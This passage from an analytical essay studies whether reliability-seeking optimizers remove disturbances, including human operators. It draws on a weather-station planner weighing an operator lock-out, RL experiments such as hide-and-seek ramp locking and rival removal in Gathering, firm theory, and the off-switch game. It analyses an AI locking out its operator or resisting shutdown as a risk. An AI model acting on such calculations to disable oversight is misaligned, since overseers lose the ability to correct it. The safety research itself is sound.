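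The calculation includes only the failures that the planner has listed. Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, warns that even the best models are wrong in ways designers may be unable to imagine. Suppose the fully improved station also has a 2% chance of failing in some way that the planner left out, and the operator can repair half of those failures too. The chance of success is then 97.7% with the operator and 97.3% without. A planner that trusted its list too much would lock the operator out and lower its own chance of success.

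The planner may also be wrong to count a reconfiguration as a failure, because an agent can learn what is worth doing from a person's decision to intervene. A model called the off-switch game is one example.

### Settling for 95%

If a 95% chance of success is enough, the planner can redesign the station and stop there, just as the paperclip maker could stop recounting. We can turn this idea into a rule in at least two ways. Under the first, the planner acts only if acting would give at least a 95% chance of success, and does nothing if the chance is already that high. Under the second, the planner gets a score of 1 if the chance of success is at least 95% at a set time and 0 otherwise, and it maximizes its expected score.

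In an online discussion of this idea, one critic said that if the broom filling the cauldron had to keep its confidence at exactly 95%, it might destroy everything else nearby, shield the cauldron from outside influences, and install a random device with slightly less than a 5% chance of destroying the cauldron. The person who had raised the idea replied that the target was 95% or more. This removes the reason to sabotage the cauldron, but under the second rule the broom could still have a reason to shield it, because later evidence might push its confidence below 95%. The second rule makes the broom maximize the chance of meeting the target, so the original problem returns in another form.

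The critic also suggested that the broom might build a vessel that fitted its definition of a cauldron slightly better, and destroy the original for materials. The proposer did not see how the first rule would lead to either outcome. That rule does seem safer, because the broom is supposed to stop once the chance of success is high enough without further action. But a badly defined goal can still cause trouble before the broom reaches the target, whatever the target is.

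The proposer noted other weaknesses in the first rule. Someone has to define what counts as doing nothing. The rule might also run into the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent reasoning about its own choice reaches a false conclusion about an option it doesn't take. It would also pass up an action that raised the chance of success from 50% to 55%. Similarly, if the best possible weather station had a 94% chance of success, a planner following this rule would keep the original, with its 87.3% chance.

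Another difficulty is that several plans may meet the target. The planner's three yes-or-no choices (the redesign, the battery and the lock-out) give eight possible plans. If the lock-out carries no risk and the operator makes no repairs, four of the plans meet a 95% target, and two of those four lock the operator out. A planner that picked an acceptable plan at random would lock the operator out half the time. With a 97% target, two of the three acceptable plans include the lock-out, and with a 99% target, the only acceptable plan includes it.

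A moderate target thus makes the lock-out unnecessary but still allows it. The designers could also tell the planner to choose the acceptable plan with the fewest changes. At 95%, that would be the redesign alone. But at 97%, the planner would have to add either the battery or the lock-out to the redesign, and the rule would not decide between them because each adds one change.

It also matters what the target applies to. Ben-Haim recommends accepting performance that is good enough and then maximizing robustness to errors in the model. In one of his examples, an engineer chooses the shape of a beam that has to carry an uncertain load. If σ* is the lowest possible stress under the expected load φ, and the engineer accepts stresses up to σ_c, the best shape can withstand errors in the load of up to

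φ(σ_c/σ* − 1).

The beam can bear a load 20% larger than expected if the designer accepts 20% more stress than the minimum, but no extra load if the designer insists on the minimum.

The shape of Ben-Haim's beam has no effect on its load, so his engineer can increase the margin of safety only by making the beam tolerate more load. An optimizer that could also restrict what people put on the beam could increase the margin that way too, and a modest target for stress would not limit how far it went. Accepting a 95% chance of success, unlike setting a stress limit, caps how much certainty is required.

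### Deadlines and side effects

A short deadline reduces the benefit of locking the operator out, because a risk of 1% a year is only about 0.02% over a week. The danger of trying to do so doesn't shrink in the same way, because most of it comes from the attempt itself. An attempt with a 0.5% chance of ruining the task would make sense for a station that has to run for a year, but not for one that has to run for a week.

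A short deadline gives less protection if the owner keeps renewing the task and the planner's objective includes later weeks, because the planner then effectively has a long task. A deadline can also rule out the harmless alternatives. If a redesign takes two months and locking people out by changing a password takes a minute, the lock-out may be the only improvement the planner has time to make.

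The designers could instead subtract a penalty for side effects from the planner's score. If the operator makes no repairs, the lock-out adds about one percentage point to the fully improved station's chance of success, so a two-point penalty would be enough to deter it. But if the station had to run for ten years with the same total risk from heat and power, the risk from the operator would grow to about 9.6%. The lock-out would then add about nine and a half points, far more than the penalty. Designers who don't know how large the benefit might become could forbid the action altogether, provided they can describe it.

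Designers also need to measure side effects against the right baseline. Penalizing any change from the station's present settings could encourage the planner to lock the operator out, because the lock-out prevents the operator from reconfiguring the station. If the designers instead compare the result with what would have happened had the planner left the operator alone, the lock-out counts as a side effect.

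The expense of preventing a loss can restrain even a cautious decision-maker. *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving* (*The Journal of Risk and Insurance*) notes that more risk-averse people don't necessarily pay more to make a loss less likely. One reason is that someone who pays for a lock and is burgled anyway ends up worse off than if they had saved the money. But the article also cites a result by Jullien and colleagues that more risk-averse people do pay more when the probability of loss is below some threshold. Caution may therefore add to the pressure to remove a disturbance when only a small risk is left. A planner that scores only success and failure lacks this restraint, because it gives failure the same score however much it spent on prevention.

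Designers can also change the score so that influencing the operator brings no benefit. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose scoring each action as if some sensitive part of the world would behave as it does under a default action. With ā for the default, the planner would maximize

Σ P(d | ā) · P(success | a, d).

This treats a disturbance the planner can influence as if it were fixed. A lock-out of the fully improved station would raise the actual chance of success to 99.3%, but the planner's score would stay at 98.3% because it would still include the operator's default 1% risk.

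Farquhar and colleagues stress that such an agent may still affect the sensitive part of the world by accident, as when a better-insulated case covers the socket the operator uses. The method is safe only if such accidents are unlikely to do much harm. It also needs a good causal model, because experiments alone generally cannot reveal the required effects over more than one step. It ignores helpful as well as harmful influence, so the planner would gain nothing by labelling the controls more clearly to prevent accidental reconfigurations.

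The designers also have to decide what the disturbance is. If it is the reconfiguration itself, the planner gains nothing by preventing it. But if it is the operator's command to reconfigure, a station that ignores the command has tolerated the disturbance, so its score would rise under all three formulas, including the one for fixed disturbances.

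## What learning agents do with disturbances they can influence

The weather-station planner knows every risk, so one can calculate whether it should lock out its operator. A learning agent has to find out by trial and error, so researchers can watch whether it comes to tolerate a disturbance, compensate for it or remove it. They can only do this if the agent can influence the source of the disturbance, which is rare in experiments on robustness. Several experiments that meet this condition rewarded the agent for keeping the world predictable. Others rewarded it only for doing well at a task, and these are more direct evidence of whether pursuing an outcome leads to control.

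### Rewarding predictability

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to avoid surprises. The agent's reward at each step is

r_t = log p(s_t),

where s_t is the current state of the world and p is a running estimate of how common that state has been so far in the episode. In Tetris, the estimate covers each square of the board separately. If a square has been full 90% of the time, finding it full again adds log 0.9, or about −0.1, to the reward. Finding it empty adds log 0.1, or about −2.3.

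The agent played on a board 4 squares wide and 10 high and received no reward for clearing rows. It still learned to play almost perfectly, because a board that keeps emptying stays familiar. It did as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. Berseth and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the states each agent visited, which measures how varied those states were. It was 5.2 for this agent, 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for an agent that sought novelty.

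The Tetris agent could not choose which blocks arrived, so it compensated by clearing them. In another task, a simulated humanoid robot learned to stay on a pedestal while the simulator pushed it and threw boxes at it, which it could not prevent. Agents in a version of the shooting game Doom learned to dodge fireballs and, according to Berseth and colleagues, to shoot enemies. In a haunted house, the agent looked for the doors to a room its pursuers couldn't enter, but found them only with an extra bonus for exploring. The same reward thus led agents to compensate for disturbances, escape them or remove them, depending on what each environment allowed.

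Some agents also avoided surprises by quitting. In Doom, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting position. In Tetris, an agent could lose quickly by piling its pieces into one tower. Berseth and colleagues prevented this by making the Doom player invulnerable and by continuing the Tetris episode after a loss. Quitting works only because these agents are rewarded for being in familiar states, so an agent that had to keep an office warm would gain nothing from it.

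### Hiding from particles or freezing them

An agent can also avoid surprises by not looking. In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues built a small world with an empty room and a room of moving particles. The agent sees only a few cells around it and can permanently freeze a particle in view by "tagging" it. A SMiRL agent scored on what it could see often stayed in the empty room and left the particles moving.

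Rhinehart and colleagues gave their own agent a learned model of the world, including the parts out of view, and rewarded it for keeping its beliefs about that world stable. The reward is the average, over the states z that the agent currently thinks possible, of

log q̄(z) − log q(z).

Here q is the agent's current belief and q̄ is the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. The log q̄ term rewards states the agent already expects, and the −log q term adds a bonus for uncertainty, which encourages exploration.

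Hiding no longer works well under this reward, because the agent knows the particles exist and loses track of them when it hides. The agent has 4 bits of uncertainty about a particle that is equally likely to be in any of 16 cells, and none about a frozen particle whose position it knows. It learned to find the particles and freeze them. Another agent, rewarded only for gaining information, found the particles and watched them without stopping them.

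The results were similar in a room with a bouncing box, which the agent learned to freeze, and in a Doom arena, where it learned to turn and shoot approaching monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues trained each method three times and tested each trained agent on 50 episodes. They compared the agents with reference policies that could see hidden information, and found that their own agent approached expert performance in several environments.

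Whether an agent hides from a disturbance or removes it therefore depends partly on what has to be predictable. An agent can look away if only its own view has to be predictable, but it has to deal with the disturbance if the whole room does. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with their reward would probably learn to trap or disable one another. They also warn that such a robot near living things might learn to "trap or destroy them", unless it expected cooperation to reduce uncertainty more. Their experiments had no living things, and the tag made removal unusually easy because it always worked on a particle in view and nobody opposed it.

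### When an agent leaves the butterflies alone

Seeking control is not the same as seeking certainty. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that could aim either to lower surprise or to raise it. Before each episode, a simple trial-and-error rule chose between the two aims. It favoured whichever had produced the larger value of

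|H − H_random| / H_random,

where H is the entropy the agent produced and H_random is the entropy that random actions produce. If random actions give an entropy of 20, lowering it to 10 scores 0.5 and raising it to 24 scores only 0.2.

In one environment, butterflies move at random and the agent can catch them. An agent trained only to minimize surprise caught them, because loose butterflies kept creating new arrangements, while one trained to maximize surprise avoided them. The adaptive agent, which chooses between these two aims, settled on minimizing surprise on a 32-by-32-square map and caught more than half of the butterflies, although it received no reward for catching them. On a 10-by-10 map, it settled on maximizing surprise and avoided them. On this smaller map, even random movement caught most of the butterflies, and the two aims changed the entropy by about the same amount. These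 results are averages over five training runs.

The adaptive agent's reward rule favoured influence in either direction, so on the small map it used its influence to preserve the disturbance. The surprise-minimizing agent also showed little tendency to seek control for its own sake, and it learned to stand still in a maze where nothing else moved.

### Making office workers more predictable

Surprise can come from people too. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, designed a controller that sets energy prices for the people in an office. Each day it receives the utility's prices and proposes its own, and the workers shift their energy use to save money. The controller's main reward is for reducing what the building pays. Arnold and colleagues added SMiRL's reward for familiar states:

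r = r_energy + α · r_surprise.

The states here are patterns of energy use, so the added term rewards the controller for making the workers' use vary less from day to day. Arnold and colleagues tested the controller only on simulated workers but planned an experiment with real ones.

With the added term's weight, α, at about 0.12, the controller reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 simulated days, compared with about 110,000 without the term. The final energy reward was the same. A weight of 0.01 made no significant difference, and the controller did worse with weights of 0.25 or more than without the term, perhaps because it explored too little.

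The controller made energy use more regular by moving it to the hours just before the expensive period. This kept the building's costs low, but Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that large peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. They attribute the problem to an effect their simulation left out. The controller had found a dependable way to save money that burdened the grid, which its model did not include.

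In all of these experiments, the designers made predictability part of the reward. The results therefore show the effects of pressure toward predictability, but they don't show that rewarding a task creates that pressure. Hugessen and colleagues' work suggests that it often doesn't. In simplified versions of the Atari games Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, agents trained on the game's score produced about as much entropy as agents acting at random.

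Arnold and colleagues' controller without the surprise term is a possible counterexample, because energy use also became more regular under it, though later. But a controller's prices usually vary less as it finishes learning, so the simulated workers may have become steadier only because their prices did. Holding prices fixed at different stages of training would help separate these explanations.

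### Hiders that lock away the ramps

The clearest case of agents removing a disturbance under a task reward comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 point otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Players can lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Neither team earns points for touching objects. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game, and neither team scores during that time.

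After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump into the shelters. After about 10 million more games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

In hide-and-seek, a shelter lets the hiders tolerate the seekers' movements, since it works wherever the seekers go. Once ramps made the shelters unreliable, the hiders removed the ramps. Their reward had no term for ramps or predictability, so this is direct evidence that a task reward can lead an agent to remove a disturbance at its source.

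The seekers next exploited a quirk of the simulator, which let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker could use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then grab the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by trying to lock every box before building. Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders locked the ramps, and OpenAI's own account, *emergent tool use*, says the company didn't know the environment supported some of the strategies.

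The number of players, the objects and the layout of the walls varied from game to game, but agents still rode boxes because the movement rule that allowed it stayed the same. With less variation, the agents went through fewer of the six stages of strategy and sometimes showed less sophisticated behaviour, such as running away. Varying the conditions is the main safeguard in the case for confinement, but here more variation went along with more manipulation of the surroundings. This may be because locking the ramps helps in nearly every layout, while a hiding place suits only some.

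The scale of training also mattered. In a test by Baker and colleagues, the default model trained on batches of 64,000 chunks of experience and took 132.3 million games to learn to lock the ramps. Runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. A weaker learner may therefore appear to leave its wider environment alone only because it hasn't found a way to remove the disturbance.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages of strategy in a simpler version of the game, including hiders building forts and seekers then using ramps.

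Hide-and-seek is a favourable setting for removing a disturbance. The designers gave the hiders a lock that the seekers couldn't open, and time to use it when no points were at stake. The seekers gain exactly what the hiders lose, so the hiders have no reason to keep them capable. A heating system, by contrast, might perform worse if it disabled the person who repairs its boiler. Even so, the hiders didn't remove the disturbance completely. Their reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock them all.

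### Removing a rival when apples are scarce

Removal has a more obvious drawback in a game called Gathering. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two players to collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. A player can fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Removing the rival earns no points, so a player gains from it only by collecting apples that the rival would have taken.

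After 40 million steps of training, players fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit rival stayed away for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful or the rival soon returned. They learned this pattern even though each player treated the other as part of its environment and didn't reason about how the other was learning.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a player can collect at most 0.2 apples per step, the two players split whatever grows, and hitting the rival takes 10 steps, during which the player collects nothing.

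| Apples that grow per step | Rival's absence | Extra apples while the rival is away | Apples missed while aiming | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 steps | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 steps | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | 25 steps | 0 | 2 | −2 |

In the last row, the player can already collect as fast as it is able to, so the rival's absence gives it nothing.

Results from the Gathering game support part of the control argument, because players rewarded only for apples learned to remove competitors. They support the sceptical view equally well, because the same learning method produced less aggression when sharing was nearly as good. Leibo and colleagues varied the supply of apples and the length of the removal, but not how reliably a player had to succeed. Their results therefore concern the benefit of removing competitors more than the demand for robustness.

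### Disturbances an agent cannot reach

Standard robust reinforcement learning tests something different. Its usual method is to train an agent against an adversary that interferes with what the agent observes or with how the world responds to its actions. The agent looks for a policy π that achieves

max_π min_ξ E[reward | π, ξ],

where ξ is an attack from a set that the researchers fix in advance. The agent's actions cannot shrink this set. Domain randomization also imposes the disturbance from outside.

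*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. It can learn to recover when an attack pushes it off course, or take a safer route if there is one. The safer route changes how exposed the agent is to attacks, but the agent has no action that could disarm the attacker.

An agent in this position may become too cautious. In a grid world with a goal and dangerous squares, Schott and colleagues found that an agent trained with a standard robust method avoided the path to the goal. Their remedy limits the attacks so that the agent can always achieve at least its best possible reward under the worst attack, plus a share α of the gap between that reward and its best possible reward without attacks. If the best possible reward is 2 under the worst attack and 10 without attacks, and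 α is 0.3, the agent must still be able to achieve at least 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4. With α at 0.3, the agent in the grid world reached the goal.

Robust reinforcement learning, like hide-and-seek, trains an agent against an opponent that tries to lower its reward. The hiders could lock up their opponents' tools, but robust reinforcement learning gives the agent no such action. An agent's good behaviour in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could reach the source of the attacks.

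### Letting the agent choose

None of these experiments varies how much reliability the task demands while letting an agent choose between tolerating a disturbance and accepting a penalty to remove it. An experiment that did both would test more directly whether demanding robustness encourages control, and it could be quite simple.

Suppose an agent has to keep a simulated office warm, and an open window ruins 10% of episodes. For 1 point, it can buy insulation that cuts the failures to 2%. For 3 points, it can jam the window and prevent them entirely. If a successful episode is worth V points, the expected scores are

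- 0.9V for doing nothing,
- 0.98V − 1 for insulating,
- V − 3 for jamming the window.

Doing nothing is best when V is below 12.5, insulating is best between 12.5 and 100, and jamming the window is best above 100. Raising V makes failure worse compared with preventing it, which is one way to demand more reliability.

With these thresholds, researchers could separate the effect of the incentives from any tendency of the agent's own. An agent that jammed the window at V = 50 would be removing the disturbance even though tolerating it would earn more reward. An agent that still insulated at V = 200 might be showing restraint, or might never have discovered what jamming does. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers could make every agent try each action early in training.

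Researchers could also run a version in which jamming the window loses the agent 3 points but has no effect on the window. If agents jammed it just as often, the cause would be poor learning rather than a preference for removing the disturbance. In another version, the person who opens the window could sometimes repair the heating.

The test would also be worth running on language models, which may hold back from attacking for reasons that don't appear in the score. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) already provides a suitable version of Gathering, in which language models write the players' policies and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. If a model didn't attack even when attacking would raise its score, the game could be repeated with the rival replaced by a machine that takes the same apples. The comparison would show how much of the restraint depends on whether the model takes its target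 to be another player or a machine.

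## How planners, animals and firms secure themselves against their surroundings

The learning agents could act only on what their designers had put in the game, such as a ramp to lock or a rival to fire at. Animals and firms can act on more things, and they often make outcomes more reliable by changing their surroundings. People do the same in kitchens, where some artificial intelligence researchers began to study this behavior around 1990.

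Hammond and Converse (1991) pointed out in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* that an agent that stays in one world for a long time can also create and maintain regularities. Earlier research on planning had mostly assumed that an agent looks for regularities that already exist. For example, cooks rarely have to search for a clean glass, because somebody keeps putting the glasses back in the same cupboard. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, had already considered agents that impose order on a domain to learn more effectively. Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995) named the practice "stabilization" in *The stabilization of environments*. The term covers any case in which an agent's own actions make its environment suit it better over time.

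*Preconditions and Appropriateness Conditions* (Converse and Hammond, 1992) uses the example of making buttered toast. An electric toaster needs power, which may go off if nobody pays the bill. People making toast don't think about the bill, because they have a separate habit of paying it. Nobody could list everything the toast depends on, since it is nearly always possible to think of one more fact that would ruin the plan. Cooks therefore handle conditions in several ways. They assume that gravity will continue, make sure the bill is paid, look in the refrigerator for butter, and plug the toaster in if they find it unplugged.

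Converse and Hammond suggest that an agent should consider enforcing a condition that it can control and that is often false when a plan needs it. The agent can ignore a condition that almost always holds and is hard to check, as long as a failed attempt does little harm. An agent that followed this advice would leave most of the world alone, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maker acts on any doubt, however small.

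The control in this example is also very local. It covers the cupboards and the bill but not the power station, because buying electricity from a company is cheap and fairly reliable. A hospital, where a power cut could kill someone, buys its own generator. How far stabilization extends therefore depends on how often things fail, how much a failure matters and what the alternatives cost.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) named "radical stabilization" and resource acquisition as possible sources of harm. They called for research into when either would be an optimal strategy, or one that a given system was likely to select. They suggested studying goals of limited scope, heavy discounting of the future, and simple systems that show these tendencies. They did not say what distinguishes radical stabilization from the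 ordinary kind.

### When changing the surroundings is cheaper

A creature can improve its prospects by adapting to its environment, moving to a new one, or changing the one it has. Cognitive scientist David Kirsh's *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* explains that changing the environment is appealing because any single design has limits. A body built for speed on flat ground is unlikely to be agile on rocks, but a creature that clears a path through the rocks can use the body it already has.

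Whether changing the environment is worthwhile depends on how much time or effort it saves. A bird with a 5% chance each day of finding a suitable ready-made site would search for 20 days on average, so it saves time if it can build a nest in a week. Squirrels store nuts in autumn because nuts are plentiful then and take much more work to find in winter. Kirsh adds that a creature should do more of this maintenance if it doesn't know when it will next have time to spare.

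Changing the environment to make one task easier can cause problems for another. Chimpanzees leave good nutcracking stones where they will need them again, but Kirsh notes that a stone left lying around might alert predators. Both effects matter to the animal, but an optimizer scored only on the number of nuts it cracks would have no reason to consider predators unless they interrupted the cracking. Changes to the environment also tend to wear off, so maintaining them takes continued effort.

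Some of Kirsh's other strategies improve reliability without controlling anything. A beaver can reject a stream that would be hard to dam, and a predator can postpone a hunt until the rain stops. A lion can climb a hill to see how a herd is arranged before attacking. In Kirsh's example, the better view raises the expected value of the hunt from 4.5 to 5, so the climb is worthwhile if the effort subtracts less than 0.5. An optimizer that has to keep a particular office warm can still gather information first, but it can't choose an easier office.

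People also rearrange things to make them easier to think about. Kirsh describes a game in which two players take turns picking cards numbered 1 to 9, and the winner is the first to hold three that add up to 15. If the players lay the cards out in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game becomes noughts and crosses. The rules and the opponent stay the same, but the players can now see a winning move instead of calculating it.

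Stopping a disturbance at its source has an advantage when the disturbance is hard to detect and does damage before anyone can respond, as with infection in hospitals. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill compare two ways of protecting patients. Staff could compensate for infections by monitoring every patient constantly and treating the infections that become severe. Hospitals instead try to keep germs away from patients. Since nobody can see whether a surface is sterile, staff disinfect everything at regular intervals, and they would go on washing their hands even if the hospital briefly had no patients. This approach restricts people's behaviour, since the staff themselves carry germs and have to wear masks and gloves.

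Removing a disturbance can require a good deal of knowledge too. In *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, an agent pushes a chaotic environment toward behaviour that the agent has chosen, which makes the environment easier to predict. Let f be the rule by which the environment really changes, f̂ the agent's model of that rule, and g the behaviour it wants. In simplified form, the agent adds a push of g − f̂ at each step, so the environment's next state is

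f + (g − f̂) = g + (f − f̂).

Besides g, only the error in the agent's model remains, so an agent that predicts its surroundings badly will also control them badly by this method. The paper also finds that the system copes better with sudden changes in noise if the behaviour the agent imposes is chaotic, because the agent then has a model of the environment's dynamics as a whole, whereas holding everything still would give it less to learn from.

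An agent's success can also make its surroundings less stable. *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (2022) models agents whose fit to their environment affects how often it changes. Depending on the model's settings, a good fit makes change either rarer or more frequent. The second case resembles a profitable firm that attracts imitators, who then spoil its market.

### Buffers, bargains and boundaries

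The best-known account of how firms deal with uncertainty is the sociologist James D. Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967). It starts from the "technical core", the part of an organization that does its main work, such as a factory's assembly line. *Reducing Uncertainty* (Kamps and Pólos, 1999) quotes his view that an organization judged by rational standards would gain by removing as much uncertainty as possible from this core.

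*The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the methods Thompson expected organizations to use. A bakery could apply them as follows.

| Method | What the bakery does | How this protects the ovens |
|---|---|---|
| Buffering | keeps a month's supply of flour | the ovens tolerate a late delivery |
| Smoothing | sells bread more cheaply on quiet days | demand varies less |
| Forecasting | bakes extra before a holiday | the bakery compensates in advance |
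| Rationing | limits each customer to two loaves | the ovens keep to their normal pace, but some customers go short |

Thompson expected organizations to forecast and adapt to changes they could not buffer or smooth, and to ration when all of these failed. Smoothing acts on the source of the disturbance. In terms of Ashby's law, it reduces the variety of disturbances, so the bakery needs fewer responses. But the bakery smooths demand by offering customers a discount, which they can refuse.

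Thompson also expected an organization to keep alternatives available among the people and firms it depends on, for example by buying from several suppliers. If only a few suppliers can provide what it needs, he expected it to seek power relative to them by signing contracts with them, bringing them into its decision-making, or joining forces with them. He proposed that the more parts of its environment constrain an organization, the more power it will seek over the remaining parts. If something similar held for artificial optimizers, designers who blocked one route to control would strengthen the incentive to use the others.

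Finally, an organization can expand to take in activities that would be crucial uncertainties if outsiders ran them. How it expands depends on its work. A manufacturer whose production runs in a long sequence may buy a supplier (vertical integration). A hospital takes in the patients it works on by admitting them to a ward. Banks and insurers expand by serving more people, which makes an insurer's results steadier without giving it control over its customers. If each customer has a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, an insurer with 100 independent customers expects 1 claim, with a standard deviation of about 1. With 10,000 customers it expects 100 claims, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the standard deviation falls from about 100% of expected claims to about 10%.

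Kamps and Pólos rewrote the central part of this theory in formal logic and checked the derivations with a theorem-proving program. Their main premises are that an organization judges its technical core by rational standards and tries to reduce uncertainty for any part judged this way. They also derived the previously unnoticed consequence that organizations will try to reduce the constraints in their environment. The theory does not apply to organizations without a separate core to protect. The proof shows what follows from the premises, but not how often real firms satisfy them.

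In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding work of resource dependence theory, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organization depends heavily on an outside party when it badly needs a resource, the outsider can decide who gets it, and there are few other sources. For example, a bakery depends much more on the only mill in the district than on any one of ten mills. Pfeffer and Salancik saw mergers, joint ventures and shared board members as ways to manage this dependence. They also described organizations that use politics to change the laws they operate under.

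### Does uncertainty make firms take over their suppliers?

Thompson did not derive his claims from data. Miner, in *Sociological Open Systems Theory*, counts 59 numbered propositions and 34 subsidiary ones, and describes them as conceptual. One way to test the idea is to study vertical integration, because a firm with an unreliable supplier can hold more stock, find another supplier, or buy the supplier and run it.

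*Make, Buy, or Ally* (2006), a meta-analysis by Inge Geyskens, Jan-Benedict Steenkamp and Nirmalya Kumar, found that whether firms did work themselves, bought it from outsiders or formed alliances depended on the kind of uncertainty they faced. Firms were more likely to do the work themselves when they could not predict how much they would need or had trouble judging a supplier's performance. They were more likely to buy from outsiders when they were uncertain about technology.

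A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a carmaker buys batteries from a supplier that has a 10% chance of letting it down in a given year. The carmaker could build its own plant, which would fail only 4% of the time. But there is also a probability *t* that a new type of battery makes the plant useless, whereas a carmaker that buys its batteries could switch to a new supplier. Owning the plant is more reliable only if

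0.96(1 − t) > 0.90,

which means that *t* has to be below 6.25%. If technology changes faster than that, a carmaker that wants a reliable supply should avoid owning the plant, even if the plant costs nothing. Control over today's source can be a liability when the firm may need a different source tomorrow. Thompson made a related point when he warned that organizations which commit future resources to solve a present problem limit their ability to adapt.

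These findings fit the view that seeking reliability sometimes leads to more control and sometimes to less. They are weaker evidence about motives, because firms also buy suppliers to weaken rivals, save tax or acquire expertise. An association between uncertainty and ownership doesn't distinguish these motives from a wish for certainty.

### What restrains a firm

The comparison of risks is the part of a firm's reasoning that applies most easily to artificial optimizers. Like the weather-station planner with its break-even rule, a firm has to weigh the danger it would remove against the dangers it would create by removing it. An artificial optimizer that could hold spare parts or switch suppliers would have the same reasons as a carmaker to prefer those methods to owning its suppliers.

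The restraints on firms carry over less well to planning programs. Competition authorities can block a merger, and courts can enforce contracts a firm would like to escape. These threats work on firms because managers and owners care about fines, prison and reputation. They would affect a planning program only if its score included them or if its owner stepped in. Competition also limits how much protection a firm can afford. A bakery that bought its own wheat farm to guard against a rare shortage might have to charge more for bread than the bakery next door. Kirsh points out that standard economic theory goes further and assumes a single firm can't change prices or the supply of raw materials at all. An optimizer with a large budget and no rivals would face neither of these limits.

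Managers also have little time. Agre and Horswill recall Herbert Simon's argument that people in organizations can master only some tasks and seek out only some of the relevant information, but that divided labour and fixed procedures help them make good enough decisions. A manager who can study five risks this month will leave hundreds of others alone. Software could examine far more, and might find cheap ways to remove disturbances that no manager would have had time to notice. Thompson also expected an organization's leaders to ask whether it was fit enough for the future, not whether it was as fit as possible, whereas a program that maximizes its chance of success has no such stopping point.

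People may make an AI agent's surroundings more stable for it. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that redesigning digital environments for AI agents is more practical than building agents that can tolerate any amount of unpredictability. Websites vary their pages for different visitors, limit how often anyone can make requests, and try to block automated programs. Small uncertainties at each step add up over a long plan. Website owners could help by offering agents an unchanging version of the site. But the request limits and blocks also protect the website, so an agent that bypassed them to make its own work more reliable would be removing the owner's safeguard.

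## Whether a human operator counts as a disturbance

An operator who switches a system off stops it from finishing its task, just as a power cut does, so in that sense both are disturbances. But a power cut comes whether or not the task is worth finishing, while an operator usually has a reason to step in, perhaps having seen that the system is about to do damage or that its designers gave it the wrong goal. The weather-station planner had reason to keep an operator who made enough repairs, but not one who only wanted the station to do something else.

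### When an off switch carries information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether the action is good for them.

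Suppose the action is worth +1 to her with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Waiting yields 0.7 if she always decides correctly, because she stops the robot exactly when the action would be bad. If she decides wrongly at a rate *e*, waiting yields

0.7(1 − e) − 0.3e = 0.7 − e,

which beats acting at once as long as *e* is below 0.3.

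| What the robot does | 70% sure the action is good | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Waits for a person who never errs | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Waits for a person who errs 10% of the time | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Waits for a coin toss | 0.20 | 0.49 |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is good gets 0.99 − *e* from waiting, where *e* is the operator's error rate, so it should wait only if the operator errs less than 1% of the time. With these payoffs, a robot that would otherwise act should defer to anyone who is wrong less often than it would be.

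The coin toss is an operator who really is just a disturbance. It stops good actions as often as bad ones, so waiting for it throws away half the value of acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch of this kind to lightning, and they have a formula that separates the two sides of an operator. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

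Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

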